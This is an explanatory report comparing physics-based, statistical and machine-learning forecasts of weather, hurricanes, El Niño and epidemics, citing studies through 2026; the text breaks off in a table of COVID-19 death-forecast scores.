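Bjerknes could not solve his equations numerically. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who joined the Meteorological Office in 1913, tried to solve them by hand. He had little faith in the Index of Weather Maps, and pointed out that astronomers predict the positions of planets very accurately even though the same arrangement never occurs twice.

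Richardson's one worked example, published in 1922, was badly wrong. He calculated that the surface pressure at a point in central Europe would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, but the pressure there had hardly changed. A rise that large is more than the usual difference between a deep storm and a strong high.

Richardson's error came from the starting state. Pressure and wind are normally close to balance over large areas, but errors in his wind data upset that balance. In his equations, the imbalance set off large gravity waves, which are fast oscillations of the air with little effect on the weather. These waves dominated the rate of change at the instant he calculated it, and he extended that rate over six hours. Lynch later ran Richardson's method on a computer with the same data and got the same pressure change, 145 hectopascals. After he filtered the fast waves out of the starting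 data, the predicted change was −0.9 hectopascals.

Jule Charney, who led a weather project set up by the mathematician John von Neumann in Princeton, avoided the problem by simplifying the equations until they no longer allowed gravity waves. For a single layer of air, this left only the rule that the air's own spin plus the spin it has from the Earth's rotation stays constant as it moves horizontally. Air that moves north in the Northern Hemisphere gains spin from the Earth, so it loses some of its own.

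In 1950 Charney's team used this rule to make four 24-hour forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Each took about 24 hours to compute. Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, recreated them and compared them with a "no change" baseline. By root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses, one forecast beat the baseline, one lost to it and two were about equal. By the S1 score, three clearly beat the baseline and the fourth was about equal. The S1 score measures errors in the differences between neighbouring places, which largely determine the wind.

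Adding more physics did not immediately improve forecasts. The United States began routine computer forecasts in May 1955, but its first multi-layer models performed worse than the single-layer model, so forecasters went back to it. Lynch writes that the single-layer model gave useful guidance for almost a decade. The bias-variance arithmetic in the previous section allows for this result, in which a simpler model forecasts better than one that is closer to the real atmosphere.

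In 1966 the American and German weather services switched to models much like Richardson's, based on nearly the full equations. The American model immediately reduced the S1 error of one-day forecasts by about five points. Even so, according to *Before 1955*, a history of atmospheric models, computer forecasts took well over a decade from 1955 to become more accurate than the "subjective method" of human forecasters.

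Forecasts have improved steadily since then. At the US weather service, the 72-hour forecast took about 15 years to become as skillful as the 36-hour forecast had been at the start, a gain of one day of lead time per decade. Ben-Bouallègue reports the same rate for the past 30 years.

This improvement came from combining the equations, which were mostly available in 1904, with better data and faster computers. Satellites and weather balloons gave better starting states, and the ECMWF computer of 2006 was about ten billion times faster than ENIAC. The equations gave meteorologists a way to use those advances. Faster computers and better satellites would have improved forecasts from the Index of Weather Maps very little, because an archive of past weather gains only one day of records each day.

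### Hurricane tracks and hurricane strength

Hurricanes allow a longer direct comparison of physical and statistical models, because the US National Hurricane Center has recorded the errors of both. In the early 1970s, its forecasters relied mainly on statistical models and SANBAR, a single-layer physics model similar to the one run on ENIAC, to predict where a storm would go. Some of the statistical models used only the storm's position, motion and date and the history of earlier storms, while others also used information about the surrounding weather.

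Global physics models with many layers began to show skill in the 1980s. By the 1990s they were consistently better than the statistical models and the simpler physics models, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* (2023). The Center warns that this comparison, which begins in 1970, does not test all the models on the same storms. It can therefore show the order in which the types of model improved, but not the exact size of the gap between them.

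A global model's run finished about an hour after the Center had to issue its forecast, so in the 1980s forecasters usually couldn't use it directly. In 1994 the Center began routinely taking the previous run, made six hours earlier, and shifting its predicted track to pass through the storm's current position.

*Evaluation of Long-Term Trends in Tropical Cyclone Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria, Knaff and Sampson, 2006) reports that the average 72-hour error in official Atlantic track forecasts fell from about 380 nautical miles in the 1970s to about 160 in 2000–2005, and attributes this mainly to better track models. Since 2001 the most accurate guidance has come from averaging several models, and all the models in the 2023 average were physics-based. Statistical track models now serve mostly as a baseline.

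Forecasts of a storm's strength, measured by its maximum sustained wind, improved much more slowly. From 1985 to 2005, errors in the official Atlantic forecasts fell by only about 0.1 knots a year. In most years from 1988 to 1995, the best 48-hour guidance came from SHIFOR, a simple statistical model based on a storm's recent behaviour and the record of past storms. Global physics models tended to have larger errors than the specialised intensity models.

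The likely reason is the size of the grid cells. A hurricane's track depends mostly on winds that extend over hundreds or thousands of kilometres, which a coarse global grid can represent. Its strongest winds blow in a ring of thunderstorms that may be only a few tens of kilometres across, and their speed depends on how the storm draws heat from the sea. Even ECMWF's main model had cells 25 km wide in 2006, and 40 km before that, which were too coarse to represent most of the ring's structure.

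Forecasters made progress by combining the two approaches. SHIPS, a statistical model of intensity, is a regression fitted to past storms, but since 1997 it has taken some of its inputs from a global physics model's forecast of the conditions around the storm. The global model predicts these large-scale conditions, which its grid can represent, and the regression uses them to estimate wind speed. From 1996 to 2005, SHIPS and GFDL, a regional physics model built for hurricanes, gave better 48-hour guidance in the Atlantic than SHIFOR. GFDL's developers linked it to an ocean model in 2000.

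Intensity forecasts still lagged behind track forecasts in 2001–2005. The official Atlantic forecasts were about equally skillful for both at 12 hours, but by 72 hours their skill was twice as high for track. Cangialosi, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Recent progress in tropical cyclone intensity forecasting at the national hurricane center*, found that intensity errors changed little from the 1970s to the early 2000s and then fell notably as the guidance improved.

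### El Niño

Day-to-day weather becomes unpredictable after a couple of weeks, but the tropical Pacific changes slowly enough to allow forecasts several months ahead. Its central and eastern waters become unusually warm during an El Niño and unusually cool during a La Niña. In the 1960s Jacob Bjerknes, Vilhelm's son, explained that El Niño grows because warm water weakens the trade winds, and weaker winds let the water warm further.

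Statistical models remained competitive for longer in forecasting the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO), which covers both El Niño and La Niña. According to *Evolution of ENSO Prediction over the Past 40 Years* (Barnston, 2015), statistical models and some physics-based and hybrid models were already capturing much of the available skill by the early 1990s. The physics-based models then improved gradually, while most of the statistical ones did not.

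Van Oldenborgh and colleagues, most of whom worked at ECMWF, compared the centre's two seasonal models with several statistical models for 1987–2001. The table shows the correlation between predicted and observed temperatures in the eastern Pacific. A correlation of 1 means that the two rose and fell in exact proportion, though the predicted changes could still be too large or too small.

| Model | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 5 months |
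|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF System 2 (physics) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| ECMWF System 1 (physics) | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Constructed analogue (statistical) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Markov model (statistical) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Fading persistence (baseline) | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The constructed analogue combines many past years, with positive and negative weights, to resemble the past year's ocean temperatures, so it doesn't need a single year that matches perfectly. It came closest to the physics-based models at a lead time of five months, when it scored 0.70 and System 2 scored 0.76. Fifteen years of data are too few to distinguish those scores. In a region farther west, it equalled both ECMWF models at that lead time. Most of the physics-based forecasts were hindcasts, meaning forecasts of past periods made afterward, and model development may have influenced them.

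These averages don't show how much accuracy varied by season. Between about March and June, one event is often ending and the next has yet to develop, so the current surface temperature is of little use for predicting the coming months. When started from March, the persistence baseline had a negative correlation for June. The ECMWF models lost much less accuracy at that time of year. For winter, however, even the persistence baseline was among the best, because an event that has formed by summer usually lasts until winter.

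Part of the springtime advantage came from data, because the ECMWF models started from measurements below the ocean surface. A pulse of warm water there can take two months to cross the Pacific before it affects surface temperatures in the east. Statistical models that use subsurface data also do better in spring than those that use only surface data. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the value of the equations, although equations are a natural way to predict how a pulse of warm water will move.

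Real-time forecasts give a stricter test. *Skill of Real-Time Seasonal ENSO Model Predictions During 2002-11* (Barnston, Tippett and colleagues, 2012) evaluated 12 physics-based, or dynamical, models and 8 statistical ones. On average, the physics-based models had a small but statistically significant advantage for forecasts that started just before the middle of the year. Most of that advantage came from the most advanced models, which simulated the ocean and atmosphere in detail and used sophisticated data assimilation and large ensembles.

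The seasonal pattern is clear in an earlier slide presentation by Barnston, Tippett and colleagues, *Skill of Real-time Seasonal ENSO Model Predictions during 2002-2011*. They tested the difference between the two groups for 108 combinations of 12 target seasons and 9 lead times. It was significant at the 5% level in 20 of them, always in favour of the physics-based models. All 20 came from forecasts whose first target season began in March, April or May. But each correlation was based on only about nine years, so a model whose true correlation is 0.8 could easily score anywhere from 0.29 to 0.96. One of the "dynamical" models was also a hybrid, with a physics-based ocean and a statistical atmosphere.

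In 2024 Azhar Ehsan and colleagues published a longer evaluation, covering 253 real-time forecasts issued from 2002 to 2023. The article *How good have models been at predicting ENSO in the 21st century?* on the US government's ENSO Blog describes the results. Statistical and physics-based models did about equally well at every lead time in forecasts issued in summer and autumn. In forecasts issued just before and during spring, the statistical models' skill at predicting conditions from early summer onwards fell sharply, much more than the physics-based models' did.

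Predicting when an event would begin was harder. The physics-based models correctly forecast the start of an El Niño more than about 60% of the time up to three months ahead, and 30–40% of the time beyond that. For La Niña, their success rate was 40–60% up to two months ahead, then fell to 20% and eventually to zero. The statistical models were worse at both, and at most lead times they missed every La Niña onset. There were only seven events of each kind in the period, so one more hit or miss changes a percentage by 14 points. The physics-based models had also received more attention, developing rapidly over those two decades while the number of statistical models stayed roughly the same.

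Newer statistical methods have had successes at longer lead times. *The 2023/24 El Niño and the feasibility of long lead ENSO forecast* predicted that event 11 to 17 months before its expected peak, using a statistical model based on subsurface temperatures. Another method, which looks for changes in how strongly temperatures in different parts of the Pacific vary together, correctly forecast in June 2022 that an El Niño would begin in 2023. Its developers calculate in *Evaluation of the Real-time El Niño Forecasts by the Climate Network Approach* that random guessing would match its 12 real-time forecasts only about 0.5% of the time. However, random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, and the developers say the method still needs to produce fewer false alarms.

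## Have learned weather models removed the advantage of physics?

Forecasting from look-alike days failed because no archive was long enough to contain a matching day. Learned weather models also forecast from an archive of past weather, yet several now beat the best physics-based models on average. This is probably because a neural network can learn how conditions in one place depend on nearby conditions a few hours earlier and apply this elsewhere, so it doesn't need a past day when the whole atmosphere matched. A global archive from 1979 to 2017, sampled every six hours, holds only about 57,000 states of the atmosphere, but each state can have a million grid points, so the archive has far more examples of local weather than of the whole atmosphere.

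### How a learned model makes a forecast

During training, the network receives a past state of the atmosphere and predicts the next one. A training algorithm compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, describe Google's newest model, which works in six-hour steps:

next six hours = network(last six hours, the six hours before that)

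Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next six-hour step, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. Random noise inside the network makes each run slightly different, and 64 runs form an ensemble.

The training score affects how a model handles unusual weather. Developers trained many early models to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow has an 80% chance of reaching 30°C and a 20% chance of reaching 40°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 32°C, although the temperature will never be 32°C. WeatherNext 3 instead minimises the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges the whole ensemble:

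CRPS = (average distance from members to outcome) − ½ × (average distance between two randomly chosen members)

A lower continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is better, and for a single forecast the CRPS equals the absolute error. A large ensemble with 80% of its members at 30°C and 20% at 40°C scores 0.4 if the day reaches 30°C and 6.4 if it reaches 40°C. A single forecast of 32°C, the ensemble's mean, scores 2 in the first case and 8 in the second.

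### Where the physics remains

Most learned models train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid. The usual choice is ERA5, from the European centre ECMWF. Forecasting centres produce reanalyses by data assimilation, which blends decades of old observations with a physics-based model's forecasts. Where instruments were sparse, much of ERA5 comes from the physics-based model, and a network trained on ERA5 can inherit its errors. For example, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) points out that ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones.

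The starting state usually comes from physics too. ECMWF produces a new estimate of the current atmosphere, called an analysis, every six hours. Because each one takes time to prepare, the latest available analysis is between 6 and 12 hours old. WeatherNext 3 partly compensates for this delay by also using hourly satellite images. At 14:00 UTC, for instance, the newest analysis is from 06:00 and the newest image is from 13:00. The model starts from ECMWF's physics-based forecast for 08:00 and adds the images up to 13:00. Rasp and colleagues found that hourly updates gained two to three hours of lead time for rain.

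Some developers are trying to replace this step as well. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) describes a system that learns to estimate the starting state. Its track forecasts for 73 tropical cyclones in 2023–24 were more accurate than those of the main American and European physics-based models. But Rasp and colleagues note that most global systems of this kind are not yet operational or have coarser grids than physics-based models. Many learned models still depend on ECMWF's physics-based model for their starting state.

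### Average scores

Rasp and colleagues tested WeatherNext 3 on all of 2024, using a version trained only on data through 2023. At weather stations left out of training, its temperature forecasts had a CRPS up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at short lead times. Part of that gain came from training on measurements at other stations. Forecasters can also use station data to correct a physics-based model's output, so the 40% overstates the network's advantage in predicting the atmosphere itself.

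The model's rain forecasts improved on those of earlier global models by up to 60% when scored against a satellite product, 30% against US radar and 10% against rain gauges. The model had trained on that satellite product, so the gauges give a more independent test.

Learned models are also improving quickly. WeatherNext 3 was about 5% better at forecasting winds, temperatures and humidity above the surface than WeatherNext 2, which came out a little over a year earlier. That improvement is equivalent to roughly six hours of lead time, whereas the historical rate of gain is a day per decade, or 2.4 hours a year.

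These are the developers' own results, but ECMWF staff have reached a similar conclusion about average skill. In *Forecasting extremes*, Gascón, Haiden and Vannière (2026) report that the centre's learned model, AIFS, forecasts large-scale weather patterns and surface conditions clearly better than its physics-based model. They leave open whether this is also true for extreme weather.

### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

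The US National Hurricane Center first used learned models in its real-time forecasting in 2025. The table below shows average Atlantic track errors in nautical miles, from the center's verification by Cangialosi and colleagues. All five columns cover the same forecasts.

| Lead time | Google DeepMind | Official forecast | European physics model | US physics model (GFS) | Statistical baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
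| 24 hours | 26.4 | 31.1 | 37.8 | 46.0 | 88.8 |
| 48 hours | 41.4 | 49.2 | 65.2 | 78.9 | 191.0 |
| 72 hours | 66.5 | 81.4 | 102.7 | 128.6 | 293.5 |
| 96 hours | 111.7 | 113.9 | 126.2 | 221.3 | 377.2 |
| 120 hours | 173.1 | 168.5 | 174.5 | 362.3 | 428.8 |

At three days, DeepMind's error was 35% lower than the European model's. At five days the two were almost equal and the official forecast was slightly better than both, though that comparison used only 59 forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind still had the lowest error at five days, averaging 87 miles, compared with 112 for the official forecast and 136 for the European model. Forecasters could consult DeepMind's predictions while preparing the official forecast, so it is not a purely human or physics-based competitor.

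Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning. The Atlantic figures roughly support this for three-day forecasts, where DeepMind's error was close to that of the European model's two-day forecasts, but not for five-day forecasts.

Worldwide results also favour the newer learned models. Chalumeau and colleagues compared ensembles on 41 tropical cyclones from 2025, scoring each by the probability it assigned to the storm's actual position. FGN, the network design behind WeatherNext 2, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the storms. Chalumeau and colleagues also mention a contrary result from *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses different storms and scoring rules. There, the US physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the learned ensembles tested.

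The results for storm strength are more mixed. In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's three-day wind forecasts had an average error of 14.6 knots, the same as the official forecast's. The two versions of HAFS, a regional physics-based model built for hurricanes, had errors of 16.2 and 17.5 knots. But in the eastern Pacific, one version of HAFS had an error of 12.0 knots at five days, compared with DeepMind's 16.7. The European physics-based model had little or no skill in either ocean, as expected for a global model with a fairly coarse grid.

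DeepMind's model also has a coarse grid, but its developers trained it on the observed positions and strengths of past storms as well. It could therefore learn what wind speed tends to go with a given large-scale pattern, much as the SHIPS regression does. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that ECMWF's learned model had negative skill for intensity in 2025. In August 2026 ECMWF added a simple correction to its single forecast, which cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. Much of the error was therefore a consistent bias.

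Preliminary figures for 2026 show a larger lead for DeepMind's model on tracks. Through 6 September, its five-day track error was as much as 30% below the official forecast's across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, and a weighted combination of several models did best.

Hurricane Isaias hit the Florida Panhandle near Destin on 9 October. The physics-based ensembles had favoured a landfall farther west, nearer Louisiana or Mississippi, and at least a day later. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a preliminary analysis by the weather company HurriLab in which DeepMind's ensemble came closest to the actual location and predicted the time to within a few hours, three days ahead. The learned ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service also beat their physics-based counterparts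 on track by a wide margin. DeepMind's ensemble predicted the storm's strength less well. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the Hurricane Center's director, Michael Brennan, said the Center's blended forecast was better.

Isaias was the only hurricane among the Atlantic's ten named storms in 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes (Commander, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, 2026), so the 2026 evidence comes largely from the Pacific. The Hurricane Center finished verifying its 2025 forecasts at the end of March 2026, so its official figures for 2026 will probably arrive around the same time in 2027.

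### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Averages mostly reflect ordinary weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested cases where a learned model has to go beyond its training data. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the hottest, coldest and windiest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the training period for nearly all the models. They counted any more extreme value in 2018 or 2020 as a record.

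The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells and on several days, so there were far fewer independent events.

They compared three learned models with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. The learned models were DeepMind's GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over all of 2020, the three learned models had lower wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times, and GraphCast and FuXi also had lower temperature errors at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time. The 2018 results showed the same pattern.

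In two-day forecasts, the learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. The models behaved as if their forecasts were loosely capped at the old record. If a model could never forecast above an old record of 38°C, its forecast would be at least 2°C too low on a day that reached 40°C and at least 5°C too low on a day that reached 43°C. HRES also tended to underestimate heat and wind records, but by much less, and its error on cold records barely changed with the margin.

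Selecting cases by their outcome can reward a bad forecaster. For example, someone who predicted record heat every day would do well in a test that used only record-hot days. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on cases where both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had predicted a record. HRES was still more accurate, although the sample was much smaller. They also counted misses and false alarms, and found that for the same share of records caught, a larger share of HRES's record predictions came true.

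The choice of reference data could also have affected the comparison. In the main test, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis. HRES still did better when they scored it and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against that ECMWF analysis, though this may have favored HRES slightly because the analysis comes from the same system.

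Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical equations are not limited to the range of past records. Another possible cause is the training score, because a model trained to minimise squared error shifts its forecasts towards usual conditions when uncertainty is high. This lowers its average error but raises its error on extremes. The effect should be smallest at short lead times, when there is less uncertainty, but the gap between HRES and the learned models was widest there, so the training score is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

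All the models in this test gave single forecasts, but two studies from October 2026 tested learned models that forecast a range of outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat, in every region and at every lead time they considered. They kept their advantage after a statistical correction of the physics-based forecasts, and measurements from weather stations confirmed the results. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that learned ensembles did better across most variables and lead times, including beyond local records. Both findings contradict Zhang and colleagues, who expected these models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data.

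The HRES result therefore applies to an earlier group of single-forecast models, not to learned models in general. The newer studies don't isolate the cause of the difference, because the models changed in more than their training score. A local record is also an incomplete test of extrapolation, because a temperature that breaks the record in Siberia may be ordinary in Spain, and a global network was trained on data from both places.

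### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

A stricter test is to hide a type of event from the network everywhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in 2025 with FourCastNet, a learned model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They trained five versions on ERA5 data:

- one with the full data
- one without any period from 1979 to 2015 in which a Category 3, 4 or 5 tropical cyclone was active anywhere
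- one with randomly chosen periods removed, to check the effect of having less data
- two with these strong storms removed from only one ocean region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific

They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The version trained on the full data and the version trained on data with random gaps both predicted that the storms would become very strong. The version trained without strong tropical cyclones did not. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every member of its ensemble predicted a weakening storm. Lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and the lowest pressure it predicted stayed above 980 hectopascals, while the pressure in ERA5 fell to 960.

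The network's training data included pressures that low and winds that strong, in extratropical storms. But low pressure and high wind are much more closely linked in tropical cyclones, so the storms outside the tropics were poor examples to learn from. The network also didn't learn from Category 1 and 2 cyclones how a stronger one would develop. A physics-based model doesn't need examples of Category 5 storms to simulate one, although its grid may be too coarse to reproduce the storm's full strength.

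Removing strong storms from the training data for only one region worsened the forecasts much less. The two versions trained this way still forecast strong storms in the region affected, though less accurately than the version trained on the full data. FourCastNet had apparently learned something about strong cyclones in one ocean that carried over to another.

GraphCast predicted Dubai's April 2024 rainfall well, even though it was unprecedented in the city's records. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a sign that learned models may handle an event that is new to one place if it resembles past extremes elsewhere. It is only one event, and results for others are mixed. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues note that learned models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

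The evidence is also mixed on how much physics the networks have learned. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's storms violated gradient-wind balance, the relation between pressure differences and wind in air that moves along a curve. Chalumeau and colleagues tested newer models by ranking storms by peak wind and by lowest pressure. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.83 in FGN and −0.84 in GenCast, another DeepMind model, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis. FGN's training scored each variable at each location separately, so it did not directly reward a correct link between wind and pressure.

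Both models still underestimated peak winds, and their storms looked more like those in ERA5 than those in the better ECMWF data later used to fine-tune them. A realistic correlation is also a much looser requirement than a physical balance. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the correlation doesn't show the models learned an explicit mechanism.

Sun's experiment covers one model, and few groups repeat such tests because retraining is expensive. It is still the most direct evidence in this section that a learned model can fail on events beyond anything in its training data. The October 2026 results on local records don't overturn it.

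### Combining equations and networks

Physics-based models can supply some of the missing examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them to simulate plausible extremes that have not yet occurred and adding the simulations to the training data. Results with FourCastNet suggest this could work, since the network handled Category 5 storms when its training data included strong ones. The learned model would then depend on how realistically the physics-based model simulated the extremes.

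A hybrid model keeps some of the equations in the forecast itself. The best-known example is NeuralGCM, which Google researchers and their collaborators published in 2024. It solves the equations for large-scale air motion and uses a neural network in place of the usual parameterisations. The developers trained the two parts together, so the network learned corrections that worked well with the equations over forecasts of several days.

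In tests, NeuralGCM was competitive with the leading learned models of the time for forecasts of one to ten days, and with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for up to 15 days. Given sea surface temperatures, it could also simulate several decades of climate and produced tropical cyclones in realistic numbers and on realistic paths. But it could not extrapolate to climates very different from today's. Its equations of motion still hold in a much warmer world, but its neural network was trained on the historical climate.

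## Do transmission models forecast the next few weeks of an epidemic better than statistics?

The transmission rate in an epidemic model depends on how often people meet, whereas the equations for moving air stay the same whatever people do. Forecasters also learn about infections late, through the people who seek care or take a test. Even so, one might still expect knowing how a disease spreads to help predict next month's cases.

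The most useful evidence comes from open contests in which teams submit real-time forecasts from any kind of model. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run one for influenza, called FluSight, since the 2013–14 season.

### Ten seasons of influenza

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten seasons of these forecasts. From 2014–15 to 2019–20, teams predicted the share of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, defined as a fever with a cough or sore throat. From 2021–22 to 2024–25, they predicted hospital admissions of patients who tested positive for influenza.

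Hines and colleagues also scored the two periods differently. For doctor visits, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities a model had given to the actual outcomes. A model that gave the outcome a probability of 0.5 one week and 0.08 the next would score 0.2. For hospital admissions, they divided a model's weighted interval score (WIS) by the baseline's to get its relative WIS. A relative WIS of 0.8 means a skill of 20%. They scored the logarithms of the counts, so that a 30% miss matters about as much in Vermont as in Texas.

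No type of model was consistently the most accurate. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models in the seasons when they forecast doctor visits, but Hines and colleagues found no consistent difference in the seasons when they forecast hospital admissions.

The length of the record probably explains part of this change. Forecasters of doctor visits had many past winters to learn from, while the hospital data came from a reporting system set up during the COVID-19 pandemic and at first included almost no normal seasons. But the mix of entries changed too. According to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, about half of the forecasts in the early seasons came from mechanistic models. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* counts only three mechanistic models in each season, out of a typical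 20 in the first and 15 in the second. With only three, a statistical test would detect only a large difference from the rest, so the recent seasons are weak evidence that the types forecast equally well.

The labels are also imprecise. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, staff sorted models partly by keywords in the teams' descriptions. They classed a model as mechanistic if its description included "SEIR" (SIR with a latent stage added) or "renewal", and as artificial intelligence and machine learning if it included "Bayesian" or "neural". A transmission model fitted by Bayesian statistics would therefore fall into both categories.

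A team's experience may matter as much as the type of model it uses. Hines and colleagues found that teams with more years in the contest tended to be more accurate, and the relationship was significant in four seasons. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* reports that seven models from returning teams beat seven from newcomers on average that season. Some of this could be selection, since teams with poor results have less reason to come back.

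Many models did not beat simple baselines. Nine of those 14 models beat the historical average at forecasting national doctor visits one week ahead, but only three beat it four weeks ahead. In 2023–24, a baseline that repeated the latest week's admissions beat nine of the 28 models CDC evaluated.

### What each kind of model does with the weekly reports

Forecasters must update a transmission model's starting state and rates every week, using a procedure that resembles data assimilation in weather forecasting. *Behavior-driven forecasts of neighborhood-level COVID-19 spread in New York City* used many copies of a transmission model, each with different rates and numbers of infected people. Each week, an algorithm called a Kalman filter moved these values towards ones that fitted the new case reports. The forecasts came from running the copies forward with contact patterns and reporting rates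 held at their latest values.

Many COVID-19 teams used a simpler mechanistic model, the renewal equation, which needs no compartments:

I(t) = R(t) × [w₁ I(t−1) + w₂ I(t−2) + w₃ I(t−3) + …]

I(t) is the number of new infections at time t. The weights w add up to 1, and each gives the share of transmission that happens a given number of time steps after a person is infected. Epidemiologists estimate the weights from pairs of people in which one infected the other. R(t), the reproduction number, is how many others each infected person infects under the conditions at time t.

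Suppose 70% of transmission happens one week after infection and 30% two weeks after, and the last three weeks had 870, 1,000 and 1,153 infections. The bracket for the latest week is 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 870 = 961, so R is 1,153/961, or 1.2. If R stays at 1.2, the equation gives 1,329 infections next week and 1,531 the week after. Fitting an exponential to the same three numbers, without any knowledge of transmission, gives 1,327 and 1,527.

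Nobody observes infections directly. People fall ill days after infection, get tested later, and appear in the reports later still. A renewal model has to infer infections from these delayed reports, so its estimate of R is least certain for the most recent days, which matter most for the forecast.

Statistical models predict directly from the reported numbers. One common model, SARIMA, compares each day with the same day a week earlier, which removes the effect of the weekend dip in testing. It then predicts the next change from recent changes and its own recent errors. A Gaussian process assumes that days close together have similar values and fits a smooth curve whose margin of uncertainty widens into the future.

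For influenza, a statistical model can also use data from earlier winters. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* describes a method that forecasts one week at a time. It draws a possible value for next week, treats that value as if it had been observed, and uses it to draw a value for the week after. Thousands of these simulated paths make up the forecast.

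### COVID-19 cases

*A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues, 2023) tests two renewal models, EpiEstim and EpiNow2, against SARIMA, a Gaussian process and the trend-fitting program Prophet. Every Sunday for 51 weeks from March 2020, each model used the previous two months of data to forecast cases in six large US states one and two weeks ahead.

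The Gaussian process had the best average score and came first in all six states. The score was the continuous ranked probability score, applied to the logarithm of cases. SARIMA and the two renewal models followed with similar scores, and Prophet was last. At two weeks, the Gaussian process's lead over SARIMA and EpiEstim was not statistically significant.

Banholzer and colleagues tested how well the models separated "hotspots", weeks in which cases rose by at least 25%, from other weeks. All three statistical models did this better than either renewal model, although renewal models might be expected to do better when cases are rising fast. Prophet did best. The researchers also split the year into phases of growth, plateau and decline, and singled out another statistical model, the Gaussian process, for doing particularly well in declines because it anticipated the peak sooner.

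The study tested all five models retrospectively, on corrected data. It shows that the two renewal models forecast these cases no better than good time-series statistics did. It did not compare any of the five with a "no change" baseline, so it doesn't show whether they were useful.

In a real-time contest in Germany and Poland, a renewal model forecast COVID-19 cases less accurately than people did. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, asked volunteers to draw their forecasts in a web application for 21 weeks from October 2020. For cases two weeks ahead, the combined human forecast had a WIS 11% below that of an ensemble of the contest's other models, while the renewal model's WIS was 40% above the ensemble's. The renewal model held R constant after the forecast date, and a few very large errors accounted for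 much of its poor score.

The crowd had only 32 members, about half of them self-described experts, and a typical forecast combined six people's predictions. The only two who took part every week also co-wrote the study. Human forecasters did have an advantage, as Banholzer and colleagues point out, because a person who reads the news can allow for restrictions that a government is about to impose. The computer models did comparatively better at forecasting deaths.

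### COVID-19 deaths

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub lets us compare individual models' forecasts of deaths. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models on weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to October 2021. The table shows some of these models' scores for the 50 states. A well-calibrated model's 95% intervals should contain the outcome 95% of the time.

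| Model | Type | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | mixed | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | mechanistic | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | mechanistic | 0.64 | 86% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | neural network | 0.75 | 84% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | statistical | 0.78 | 77% |
| IHME-SEIR | mechanistic | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline (latest week repeated) | statistical | 1.00 | 88% |
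| UMich-RidgeTfReg | statistical | 1.18 | 63% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | mechanistic | 1.37 | 31% |

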